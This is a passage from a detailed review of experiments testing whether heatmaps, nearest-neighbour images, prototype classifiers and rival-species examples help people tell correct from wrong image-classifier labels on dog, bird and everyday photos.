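The same calculation for everyday objects also gives about 85%. On this basis, people shown heatmaps or the nearest images still beat the AI on everyday objects, while the label-only group matches it. On dogs, no group beats the AI. The nearest-images group's reported lead over the AI was already uncertain, because it was only 1.7 points and most of the estimate depends on roughly a hundred judgements of easy, correct labels.

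Reweighted results don't always favour explanations. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), people decided, with an AI's advice, whether to accept or reject alignments between 2D and 3D images. After the researchers reweighted the cases to match the AI's real error rate, people scored 68% with explanations and 71% with the advice alone.

### Why heatmaps rarely expose a wrong label

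As with the bee-eater, a heatmap usually marks the main object in the photo whether or not the label is right. When the classifier mistook an Eskimo dog for a malamute, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation both marked the dog's face. A person trying to identify the breed would look there too, so the heatmap makes the AI's answer seem sensible.

Selvaraju and colleagues had noticed something similar when they looked at a classifier's failures, and counted it as a strength of Grad-CAM that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". Such explanations help an engineer find out what went wrong, but they can mislead a person who has to decide whether to accept the label, because they make a wrong answer look reasonable.

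Grad-CAM's own early experiments didn't test whether its heatmaps help people spot wrong labels. In one, where every label was correct, 54 crowd workers saw heatmaps from two classifiers that had given the same label, and rated which classifier seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, they favoured the more accurate classifier by 1.27 points with a sharper version of Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with an older method. This suggests that heatmaps can help people choose between classifiers.

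In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) describe the limitation as a difference between "where" and "what". A heatmap can show that a dog's ears mattered, but not whether the classifier responded to their being pointed or round. They recruited 1,150 crowd workers to test when this matters. Participants studied photos with the AI's answers, and most groups also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the AI's answers for new photos without heatmaps.

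One classifier told huskies from wolves using the background. By the last session, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted its answers correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen no heatmaps. The heatmaps made the flaw easy to see because they highlighted the snow instead of the animal. Another classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six heatmap methods helped people predict its answers. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked more alike in the two classes, as they do for most dog breeds. But they tested only three pairs of classes, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the pattern.

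The results for the classifier-independent heatmap fit this account. On dogs, people who saw it caught more of the wrong labels than any other group (46%). Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to scepticism caused by poor heatmaps, which covered the dog's whole body or even irrelevant areas. But this group also rejected more correct labels. Its gap between a and b was 17 points, the same as in the label-only group, so the heatmap made people harder to persuade without making them better at recognising breeds.

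People can check a label by comparing the photo with the nearest images. In one case, this exposed a mix-up between a chameleon and a stick insect, which look quite different side by side. The nearest images also helped people accept correct labels for odd photos, such as one of partly hidden African hunting dogs. For a photo labelled "caldron", the program found a training image of the same man in a very similar scene. People who use a classifier on their own photos are less likely to get such a close match, so the experiment may overstate how much the images help.

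With dogs, the comparison can mislead people. If the AI labels an Eskimo dog a malamute, the program shows the malamutes that look most like the dog in the photo, and they look very much like it. The display never includes the correct breed when the AI is wrong, so people can't see that another breed would fit better. For this reason, a later experiment with birds added photos of rival species.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets to familiarity, since people know everyday objects but few are dog experts. Before each question, they asked participants whether they knew the class. In the label-only groups, people said yes for 80% of the object questions and 42% of the dog questions. But people who said they knew the breed were right 61.9% of the time, and those who said they didn't were right 61.6% of the time. Perhaps those who said yes had only heard of the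 breed, or perhaps knowing what a malamute looks like isn't enough to rule out an Eskimo dog. Dog breeds are both less familiar and more alike than everyday objects, and the experiment can't separate the two effects, though including a group of dog breeders would have helped.

Some of the recorded errors are also disputable. Among the medium everyday photos that people shown the nearest images got wrong, about 63% had a questionable official label. One shows a spider prominently in its web, and the official label is "spider web". Accepting the AI's label "spider" counts as overreliance, although most people would call that label correct.

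### Automatic scores for heatmaps

Researchers who develop heatmap methods mostly test them without users, because automatic scores are cheap. Three common scores compare the heatmap with a box that a person has drawn around the object:

- The pointing game checks whether the brightest point of the heatmap lies inside the box.
- Intersection over union divides the area that the shaded region and the box share by the total area they cover.
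- Weakly supervised localisation draws a new box around the shaded region and counts the heatmap as correct if the intersection over union of the two boxes is above 0.5.

Heatmaps score higher on all three measures when they mark the object, but they tend to mark it even when the label is wrong. So there is little reason to expect high-scoring heatmaps to help people catch errors.

Nguyen and colleagues checked whether people were more accurate on photos whose heatmaps scored well. For Grad-CAM on everyday objects, the correlations were 0.22 for intersection over union, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for localisation. In every other case, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. A correlation of 0.22 means the score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between photos.

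The true relationship may be somewhat stronger than this. Only about two people judged each photo with each kind of heatmap, so people's accuracy on a photo was usually 0%, 50% or 100%, and such noisy figures push correlations toward zero. The analysis also covered only photos with correct labels, so it didn't test whether a well-placed heatmap helps people reject wrong ones.

Other experiments also find that automatic scores are poor substitutes for tests with people. Colin and colleagues looked at faithfulness, which is how much the classifier's score drops when researchers remove the pixels the heatmap marks as important. The methods with the best faithfulness scores were among the least useful to people. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, asked 166 people with computing degrees to estimate, from a few heatmaps, how often a classifier gets a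 certain class right. Their estimates were off by about 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20 with a method called guided backpropagation and 21 with LIME. Yet guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven automatic scores.

One localisation score, the share of the heatmap's total brightness that falls inside the box, did better in that experiment. Higher values went with better estimates in two of the three groups. But for five of the other six scores, higher values went with worse estimates in at least one group. The experiment used only 12 classes, so a few unusual ones could have produced some of these patterns. Still, Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, also concludes that automatic scores typically don't match results from users.

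### People who know how the explanations work

Crowd workers may gain little from heatmaps because they don't know how to read them, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the everyday-objects experiment with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used the nearest images were right 76.7% of the time.

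The ranking is the same as for the crowd workers, and the scores are similar (72.6% and 76.1%). Knowing how a heatmap works doesn't seem to make it much more useful for this task. That makes sense if the heatmap contains little information about whether the label is right.

However, eleven people are too few to be sure of the difference between the two explanations. The difference is only a little over two standard errors, and accuracy varied a lot among the five Grad-CAM users. The groups may also have differed from the start, because the researchers recruited Grad-CAM users who knew heatmaps well and nearest-image users who knew nearest-neighbour methods well. No expert worked with only the label and confidence score, so the experiment can't show whether either explanation helped experts.

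## Telling right from wrong bird identifications by their explanations

In the dog experiment, participants judged one label at a time and never saw an argument for a different breed. In *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues also showed people four answers for the same photo, each with its own explanation, and asked which was right. People chose correctly about 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

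They ran 19 studies with 950 Mechanical Turk workers, 50 in each. Some studies used Grad-CAM heatmaps. The others used BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, three classifiers designed to explain their answers by showing the actual steps that lead to them.

### Photos that people can't label from memory

Most of the studies used CUB, a standard collection of 11,788 bird photos covering 200 species. Wah, Branson and colleagues found the photos on Flickr and had crowd workers check them, as they describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. Some species, including many sparrows, look so alike that even expert birdwatchers can barely tell them apart, so participants had to rely on the explanation.

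Kim and colleagues also hid the names of the classes that the AI had predicted. This mattered most in the studies with everyday photos from ImageNet, where a name like "typewriter" would have let participants judge the prediction without any explanation. The drawback is that real classifiers do show their users the predicted class.

### How the three classifiers reach an answer

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, which processes a photo as many small squares, 33 pixels wide in the version that Kim and colleagues used. BagNet scores each class using each square alone, which produces one heatmap per class. It then averages each heatmap and predicts the class with the highest average.

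BagNet ignores how the squares are arranged, so a picture of five loose wheels would count as better evidence for a bicycle than a photo of a real bicycle. But its heatmaps show exactly how much each part of the photo contributed, which can reveal that it relies on unexpected features. When Brendel and Bethge looked at the most influential squares, they found that BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it.

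ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced, compares parts of a photo with "prototypes", small patches from training photos that stand for typical parts of a species, such as its head. It has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species. A neural network first turns the photo into a 7-by-7 grid and describes each cell with a list of numbers. Each prototype is a list of the same length. For each prototype, the program finds the cell with the most similar list and computes a score from the distance d between the two:

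similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The constant ε is tiny, so the score is high for a close match and approaches zero for a poor one. In one photo of a clay-coloured sparrow, the head prototype for that species scored 3.954, and the one for Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. For each species, the program multiplies all the scores by learned weights and adds them up, then picks the species with the highest total. Chen and colleagues compare this with how ornithologists explain an identification by pointing to telling parts of the bird.

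ProtoTree arranges its prototypes as a series of yes-or-no questions. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) compares it to the board game "Guess Who?". At each step, the program checks whether the photo contains one prototype, and the result determines which prototype it checks next. For example, it identifies a bird with a red chest and a black wing, but no black stripe near the eye, as a scarlet tanager. The probability that a prototype is present is e^(−d), where d is again the distance to the closest part of the photo, so a distance of 0.1 gives 90% and a distance of 2 gives 14%. One identification takes about eight steps on average, whereas ProtoPNet compares the photo with all 2,000 prototypes.

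### What Kim and colleagues left out

In pilot studies, the full explanations overwhelmed people. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues therefore removed the similarity scores, weights, totals and the heatmaps that show where each match lies. The simplified explanation showed ten pairs of image patches per species, in random order, and participants rated how similar the two patches in each pair looked.

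The ProtoTree had 511 nodes and up to ten steps. Participants saw the AI's decisions for all but the last two steps, then made those two themselves to arrive at one of four species. They had first practised on a simple decision tree for fruit and got 86.5% of the practice questions right, so their later mistakes probably don't come from misunderstanding how a tree works.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and rated on a four-point scale how confident they were that the prediction was right or wrong. Half of the ten predictions were wrong. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four classes side by side and tried to choose the correct class. The four classes were the AI's top four when its prediction was right, and its top three plus the correct class when it was wrong.

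The distinction task guards against people's tendency to confirm whatever they see. Someone who finds every explanation convincing can accept them all in the agreement task, but must still reject three of the four options in the distinction task. Comparing the options may also show people how weak a heatmap or match is.

### One prediction at a time

The table shows how often people believed the predictions in the agreement task. As before, a is the share of correct predictions they accepted, and b is the share of wrong predictions they accepted.

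| Explanation and photos | a | b | a − b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |
| Grad-CAM, everyday photos | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 points |
| BagNet, everyday photos | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 points |

On average, people accepted 60% of the wrong predictions, which Kim and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. The low values of a − b show that people were poor at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues also conclude that explanations make people trust predictions even when they are wrong, but the study can't show that explanations increased trust, because no group judged predictions without them.

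Kim and colleagues left out such a group because, with the class names hidden, its members would have had no basis for judging the predictions. That is true, but their answers would have shown how often people accept predictions by default. Most people would expect a working classifier to be right more than half the time, and the classifiers in these studies are normally right on 67% to 82% of photos. Participants accepted about 65% of all predictions, and they might have accepted as many without explanations. In three of the six rows, the share of wrong predictions they accepted isn't clearly different from 50%.

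Hiding the species names was a particular handicap for Grad-CAM, because a heatmap over a bird's wing does little to show whether the AI is right if the viewer doesn't know which species it predicted. In a version of the task described in the supplementary material for *HIVE*, people also saw three sample photos of the predicted class. Overall accuracy rose by 5.3 points with Grad-CAM and 7.1 points with BagNet. Most of the gain came from correct predictions, which people accepted about 9 points more often, while they accepted wrong ones only about 3 points less often. In the dog experiment, photos from the predicted class also helped people confirm right labels more than spot wrong ones.

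### One answer out of four

| Explanation and photos | Found the correct class when the AI was right | Found the correct class when the AI was wrong | Found the AI's choice when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| BagNet, birds | 45.6% | 32.0% | 30.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 54.5% | not tested | not tested |
| ProtoTree, birds | 33.8% | not tested | not tested |
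| Grad-CAM, everyday photos | 51.2% | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| BagNet, everyday photos | 38.4% | 26.0% | 34.0% |

The Grad-CAM heatmaps for birds mostly revealed the AI's answer, as the red and green words did in the hotel reviews, so the 71.2% probably doesn't show that people recognised the right species. Kim and colleagues kept the differences in brightness between the four heatmaps, so the AI's choice often stood out. When the AI was right, anyone who picked the strongest heatmap was right too. When the AI was wrong, people could still find its choice 53.6% of the time if asked for it, but they found the correct species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

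The classifier behind these heatmaps is right on 81% of the usual bird photos. With that mix of right and wrong answers, participants who performed as they did here would choose correctly about 63% of the time, so they would do better to accept the classifier's answer every time.

People found BagNet's choice only about half the time on birds the AI had identified correctly, and 30% of the time on birds it had misidentified. Its choice should have been the easiest to find, because it is the class with the strongest heatmap, but the heatmaps for BagNet's leading classes evidently look much the same to people.

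Kim and colleagues tested whether not knowing what an everyday photo was meant to show lowered participants' accuracy. Some photos contain several objects, so in another version of the task they told participants the correct class. Accuracy did not improve. On photos the AI had labelled correctly, participants using Grad-CAM were 49.2% accurate when told the class and 51.2% accurate when not told, a difference well within chance.

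Someone can know that a photo shows a typewriter and still not know which heatmap is for "typewriter", because, as with the dogs, the heatmaps mark the main object whether or not the class is right. On everyday photos that the classifier had labelled correctly, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap lay on the main object 95% of the time for the correct class and 93% for the runner-up.

The figures for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree cover only photos that the AI had identified correctly, so we don't know whether prototypes help people find the right species when the AI is wrong, which is when they would need the help. Kim and colleagues cut the ProtoPNet task to four correctly identified photos because its explanations took so long to examine. ProtoTree's figure of 33.8% counts only cases where people got two yes-or-no decisions right. If both were equally hard, people were right on each about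 58% of the time.

These figures are rough. With 50 people per study, most of the averages have a margin of error of 6 to 10 points. Five people also judged each set of photos, so one unusually hard set could lower a tenth of the results.

### What counts as similar

ProtoPNet and ProtoTree explain an identification by pairing parts of the bird with image patches that the model scores as similar. These explanations work only if people also see the similarity. For ProtoTree, people's similarity ratings were almost uncorrelated with the model's scores (correlation 0.06).

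Kim and colleagues report a gap for ProtoPNet as well, but the evidence is weaker. They correlated people's ratings with the model's ranking of its matches, so agreement would give a negative correlation. The correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, and neither was significant. Judging from the reported p-values, each was computed from only about ten points, too few to rule out substantial agreement.

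Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) provide better evidence in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. They showed crowd workers patches from images of birds, cars and animals, next to the prototypes that had most influenced the AI's answer. The workers judged the patch and prototype similar in 40% of ProtoPNet's matches and 35% of ProtoTree's. The best of the six prototype classifiers compared reached 43%.

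Brendel and Bethge had already warned of this problem. Two patches can have similar lists of numbers inside a network without sharing anything a person would notice. Training also doesn't require a real resemblance. Davoodi and colleagues explain that the classifier gets the answer right as long as the photo is closer to the right class's prototype than to those of other classes, even if it isn't very close to any of them.

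Participants used the explanations as intended. In every study with prototypes, they rated the patches of the species they chose as more similar than those of the species they rejected. They judged the similarity themselves, however, and often reached a different answer from the AI.

### Do the simplified explanations still represent the models?

Davoodi and colleagues object that *HIVE* doesn't test prototype classifiers as they actually work. ProtoPNet weighs prototypes from all species by their scores, but participants saw them sorted by species and without scores. The display also outlined each matched region with a rectangle, which can cover much more than the region that mattered, so a match in the background may seem to include the bird. They also question whether people can use a four-point similarity scale reliably, and whether it makes sense to judge prototypes by the choices of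 people who can't tell the species apart.

In Davoodi and colleagues' own test, participants saw the ten strongest prototypes in order, each with a relative confidence and a number for its species, and guessed which species the AI had predicted. They were right 96% of the time for ProtoPNet, which the researchers take as a sign that people understand how it makes predictions.

But this result was almost inevitable, because people could work out the AI's answer without looking at the birds. If seven of the ten prototypes carry the number 12, the AI has probably chosen species 12. The researchers had also kept only the photos for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the AI's answer. Kim and colleagues hid the scores to prevent such shortcuts, because they wanted to know what people themselves considered similar. If they had shown the totals in the distinction task, participants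 could have picked the highest one, which is the AI's answer.

The objection still limits what *HIVE* can show. A user might infer from a narrow margin between two species that the AI is unsure, but participants never saw the margins. The 54.5% for ProtoPNet therefore measures how well people do with pairs of patches, not with everything the classifier could show them. The objection applies less to the ProtoTree result, and Davoodi and colleagues accept *HIVE*'s tests of ProtoTree as adequate because those tests keep the structure of the tree.

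Colin and colleagues argue that simplifying an explanation for the experiment gives it an unfair advantage over explanations that were simpler to begin with, because being too complicated for people to use is a real weakness. If they are right, the unsimplified ProtoPNet might have done worse than 54.5%.

### Predicting the AI's answer is a different skill

Davoodi and colleagues tested whether people could predict the AI's answer, not whether they could judge if it was right. Other researchers have tested the same skill with heatmaps, and their results are sometimes more encouraging than results on people's decisions.

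In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), 64 people with a technical background predicted whether a classifier would detect the cat or horse in a new photo. For each of 14 photos, they first studied 12 similar ones and saw whether the classifier had succeeded on each. Half also saw heatmaps for the 12 examples. Those who saw heatmaps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one photo per person.

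People were much better at predicting the classifier's successes than its failures. Their predictions were right for 79.4% of the photos in which it correctly detected the animal, but for only 36.7% of those in which it missed one. They expected the classifier to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only 42.9% of these photos. Heatmaps also drew people's attention to features that heatmaps can mark, such as a horse's legs, and away from colour and background, which is a drawback if the classifier failed because the photo was dark.

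Colin and colleagues found larger gains with their images of wolves and huskies, and smaller ones with two families of leaves that few people could tell apart. By the last session, people who had studied the leaves without heatmaps predicted the classifier's answers 78.6% of the time, compared with 86.3% for those who had studied them with the best of the six heatmap methods.

Neither experiment asked people whether the classifier was right, and people who can predict an AI's answers can't necessarily tell which ones are wrong. A participant who learned to imitate the leaf classifier perfectly would repeat all of its mistakes and have no reason to reject any of them. To catch a mistake, people also need some independent idea of the correct answer. They can tell that a classifier is wrong to call a husky in the snow a wolf because they can recognise a husky, but they can't do the same for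 leaves or sparrows. Similarly, in the Grad-CAM results on birds, people could often find the AI's wrong choice but not the right species.

### What people want from explanations

People may value explanations even when the explanations don't help them spot errors. At the end of each study, Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. On average, participants wanted 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2 points for automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 points for self-driving cars. One participant wanted to be able to question the AI when the stakes were high, while another would have switched for one extra percentage point of accuracy.

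These figures probably overstate how much accuracy people would give up for explanations. In the driving example, participants who had judged BagNet's predictions on everyday photos wanted 17.5 extra percentage points of accuracy, while those who had judged ProtoTree's wanted 5.1. But BagNet is right on 66.7% of its photos and ProtoTree on 81.7%, so both groups asked for roughly 85% accuracy. Many people may have had a minimum accuracy for a self-driving car in mind, with or without explanations.

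*Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 people who already used Merlin by choice, a phone app whose AI identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Three of the paper's five researchers also worked on *HIVE*. Some interviewees knew almost nothing about birds and others were experts. Each saw three real identifications from the app, two of them wrong, with mock-ups of four kinds of explanation: a heatmap, similar photos, a list of features, and parts of the bird matched with parts of other photos.

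Fourteen of the 20 participants named the matched parts as their favourite, often because birders explain identifications to each other this way. However, some of the matched parts were feet, which distinguish very few species. Many participants found the heatmaps too coarse, and a common complaint was that they were "just highlighting the bird". Several thought the similar photos added little to the sample photos the app already shows.

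However, the researchers designed these matches by hand, and a real prototype classifier produces many matches that look wrong to people. One user said that matches that didn't look alike would make them more sceptical of an identification. With ProtoPNet, such a user would often doubt correct answers.

Only seven of the 20 users mentioned using explanations to decide when to trust the app. Fourteen wanted to learn to identify birds themselves, and others hoped to find out what kind of photo the app handles best. Experiments that ask people to accept or reject an answer don't measure either of these benefits, but they are relevant to one user's worry that a convincing explanation for a wrong identification would teach beginners something false. Before seeing any of the mock-ups, eight users had asked for something simpler, a display of the app's confidence.

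## Showing example birds from rival species

An elegant tern and a Caspian tern are both white seabirds with a black cap and a bright bill. If an AI labels an elegant tern "Caspian tern" and shows the most similar Caspian terns from its training photos, the match looks convincing, and nothing on the screen suggests another species. Thirteen participants accepted this wrong label in an experiment reported in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022). Across all the bird photos, people who saw similar images of the named species accepted 66.8% of the wrong labels, about the same as in the dog experiment. People who saw no such images accepted 58.8%. *PCNN* gives the 66.8% figure as 81.5%, but that is the share of all labels, right and wrong, that this group accepted.

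### Matching parts of the bird

A photo can resemble a training image for reasons unrelated to the animal. One classifier that compared whole images labelled an ibex "parachute" because the photo showed clouds in a blue sky. Nguyen and colleagues therefore built two classifiers that compare parts of images. Both first find the 50 training images most similar to the photo as a whole. They then divide each image into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and rank the 50 again, using only the five best-matching pairs of patches for each. The answer is the most common class among the top 20.

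The first classifier, EMD-Corr, finds the pairs with the earth mover's distance. This treats the patches of one image as piles of earth and those of the other as holes, and looks for the cheapest way to fill the holes. Moving earth between similar patches costs little, so most of it goes there. The distance between the two images is then

distance = Σ d_ij · f_ij

where d_ij is the dissimilarity between patch i of the photo and patch j of the training image, f_ij is the amount of earth moved between them, and the sum covers the five pairs with the largest flow. The second classifier, CHM-Corr, uses a separate network to find the counterpart of each patch, such as the other bird's beak. It ignores the patches that contribute little to the overall resemblance and adds up the similarity of the five closest remaining pairs.

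The explanation consists of up to five training images of the predicted class, with boxes around the five matched patches in each image. Some participants saw the same kind of display without the boxes.

The experiment used the accept-or-reject task. It had 355 crowd workers for CUB's bird photos and 354 for everyday photos from ImageNet, or about 60 per condition. Each person judged 30 labels, and half of all the labels were wrong. Everyone saw a confidence score and, before each question, some sample photos of the named class. In the table, a is again the share of correct labels that people accepted, and b is the share of wrong labels they accepted. Some of these rates are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance figures.

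| Explanation | Birds: accuracy | Birds: a | Birds: b | Everyday photos: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.5% | 89.9% | 58.8% | 81.6% |
| Nearest whole images | 64.8% | 96.3% | 66.8% | 75.8% |
| EMD-Corr, no boxes | 64.1% | 92.9% | 64.6% | 77.7% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes | 67.6% | 84.9% | 49.7% | 78.9% |
| CHM-Corr, no boxes | 65.7% | 92.7% | 61.2% | 77.6% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes | 69.7% | 86.0% | 46.6% | 77.2% |

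On birds, both groups with boxes were significantly more accurate than every group without them. With CHM-Corr, the boxes lowered acceptance of wrong labels by about 15 points and of correct labels by about 7, so people became more sceptical but also better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that part-matching helps because the boxes sometimes mark background or uninformative patches, which gives people a reason to doubt the label. This is more plausible than their other suggestion, that part-matching selects more varied images. Variety can't be the main reason, since the images without boxes helped little or not at all.

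On everyday photos, the boxes made no significant difference, and people without any explanation did best. But each classifier had its own set of photos and made its own mistakes, so the mistakes in the no-explanation group may have been easier to spot. Comparisons with the no-explanation group on birds have the same problem. Participants also had to pass a short test using their own group's display to take part, so those who passed may have differed between groups.

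The boxes' advantage on birds also depends on the AI being wrong half the time. If the AI were right 85% of the time, roughly as often as these classifiers are, the same acceptance rates would give accuracies of 81% with CHM-Corr's boxes, 83% with no explanation and 87% with the nearest whole images.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the accuracy of teams in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people judge the rest.

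| Classifier and explanation | Everyday photos: AI alone | Everyday photos: team | Birds: AI alone | Birds: team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary classifier, none | 86.1% | 88.6% | 87.4% | 87.5% |
| Nearest whole images | 86.0% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 86.7% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes | 85.9% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes | 85.4% | 87.9% | 85.5% | 86.3% |

Explanations contributed little to this result, which the paper presents as complementary performance. On everyday photos, the team without explanations gained as much over its AI as the CHM-Corr team did, so the gain came from dividing the work between people and the AI. On birds, the average gain was 0.02 points. The CHM-Corr team gained the most there but still had the lowest accuracy of the four teams, because its classifier was the weakest.

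### One example from each likely species

Even with boxes, all the images come from the species the AI predicted. *PCNN*, short for "probable-class nearest neighbors", instead shows one image from each of the five species the classifier rates most probable. Each image is the training photo of that species most similar to the new photo. A person deciding whether a bird is a Caspian tern then sees one Caspian tern and four birds of other species.

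The right species can therefore appear on the screen even when the AI's label is wrong. The bird classifier that *PCNN* started from ranks the right species first for 85.9% of photos and in the top five for 97.5%. So when the top-ranked species is wrong, the right one is still in the top five about 82% of the time.

Sixty volunteers from the researchers' institution tested the display, each judging 30 labels. One group saw five images of the named species, and the other saw one image from each of the five most likely species.

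| | Five images of the named species | One image from each of five species |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted correct labels (a) | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Accepted wrong labels (b) | 77.7% | 50.7% |
| Gap (a − b) | 13.3 points | 29.1 points |
| Accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |

Acceptance of correct labels fell by 11 points, while acceptance of wrong labels fell by 27. The gap between the two acceptance rates more than doubled, so showing rival species did more than make people suspicious of labels in general.

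The 10-point gain in accuracy is slightly inflated, because 53% of the labels in the first group were wrong, compared with 50% in the second. If both groups had the same share of wrong labels, the gain would be about 8 points, which is still more than three standard errors.

A larger problem is that no participants in *PCNN* judged the labels without examples. In the patch-matching experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people without an explanation scored 65.5% on birds from the same collection, about the same as people shown rival species in *PCNN*. Showing rival species may therefore only undo the harm that same-species images cause. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, though. The crowd workers in the patch-matching experiment had passed an entrance test and saw six sample photos of the named species before each question, whereas *PCNN* had no formal check for careless participants.

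### When the extra caution pays off

Rejecting more labels helps only if enough of them are wrong. Putting the acceptance rates from *PCNN* into the formula for team accuracy, p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b), gives the following estimates:

| AI's accuracy (p) | Same-species images | Rival species |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 56.6% | 64.5% |
| 60% | 63.5% | 67.6% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 77.2% | 73.7% |
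| 88.6% | 83.2% | 76.3% |

People would be equally accurate with the two displays if the AI were right about 71% of the time. The classifier in the experiment is right on 88.6% of ordinary bird photos. At that rate, showing rival species would make people about 7 percentage points less accurate than showing same-species images, and both groups would be more accurate if they accepted every label. Showing rival species could still be the better choice if accepting a wrong label does much more harm than rejecting a correct one, for example in a survey of endangered birds.

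The program could also show rival species only when the AI is unsure. The ordinary classifier in the patch-matching experiment had a confidence below 55% on about 8% of bird photos, and the published figures imply that it was right on about 39% of those. That is well below the break-even point, although people's acceptance rates might differ on such photos.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with questions instead of photos in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. On questions where a language model had low confidence, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People can't use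 a rival answer to spot a mistake if that answer is also wrong or if they can't judge between the two.

A list of rival labels without example images can also grow longer when the AI is less sure. A conformal prediction set, for example, includes enough labels to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) reports a large online experiment that tested these sets. On easy images, they were no better than a single label or a fixed number of labels, and sometimes worse. They helped somewhat on images unlike those the AI had learned from, especially when the sets were small.

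A computer can also make the comparison with rival species. *PCNN* trained a second network to judge whether two photos show the same species. Multiplying this network's scores by the classifier's probabilities raised the classifier's accuracy from 85.83% to 88.59%. The participants judged labels from this improved classifier, so they were looking for mistakes that remained after a computer had made the same comparison. It isn't clear how much a person can still add.

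### Examples that look similar to people

*PCNN* describes itself as the first work to report that examples from several classes help people decide. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) had already tested a similar approach in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*. Their participants decided whether a photo showed a butterfly or a moth, and saw the most similar butterfly and the most similar moth from the training data, but no label from the AI.

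People were right 60.5% of the time when an ordinary classifier chose the two examples, and 77.5% of the time when the examples were random. The classifier was 97.5% accurate, but the photos it treated as similar didn't necessarily look similar to people.

Liu and colleagues then collected 4,000 judgements from crowd workers about which of two images looked more like a third. They trained a new classifier to get the labels right and also to agree with these judgements, by minimising

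λ · (classification loss) + (1 − λ) · Σ max(0, d(r, s) − d(r, t) + 1)

Here r is the reference image, s is the image people found more similar to it, t is the other image and d is the distance inside the network. The second part is zero when s is at least 1 closer to r than t is, and λ is 0.5. With examples chosen by this classifier, people's accuracy rose to 95.3%. On chest X-rays, people without medical training detected pneumonia with 79.1% accuracy when shown this classifier's examples, 63.8% with the ordinary classifier's examples and 65.9% with random ones.

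This effect is much larger than in *PCNN*, but choosing between two classes is easier than judging one label out of 200. *PCNN* chose its images by distances inside an ordinary classifier, so it might benefit from the same training.

The choice of examples can also steer people toward the AI's answer. When Liu and colleagues showed the most similar image from the class that the AI predicted and the least similar one from the other class, people's accuracy with the ordinary classifier rose from 60.5% to 79.5%. This steering helped because the AI was nearly always right. The researchers advise against choosing examples this way in practice because it would probably cause overreliance.

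Another remedy is to show typical examples of the class the AI named, instead of the most similar ones. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this with handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that their 98 participants were unlikely to know. If the AI misreads an odd-looking digit, the most similar examples will be odd in the same way, while typical ones make it easier to see that the digit doesn't match the class.

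Unlike *PCNN*, showing people typical examples instead of the most similar ones made them warier of wrong labels but barely changed their ratings of correct ones. On a five-point scale of correctness, people shown typical examples rated wrong labels 2.49 and correct labels 4.33, while people shown the most similar examples rated them 2.83 and 4.35. People shown typical examples were also faster, taking 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7. However, the program finds typical examples by comparing each image with the median image of its class, which works for centred digits but would work poorly for birds in different poses.

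### Letting people choose which parts to compare

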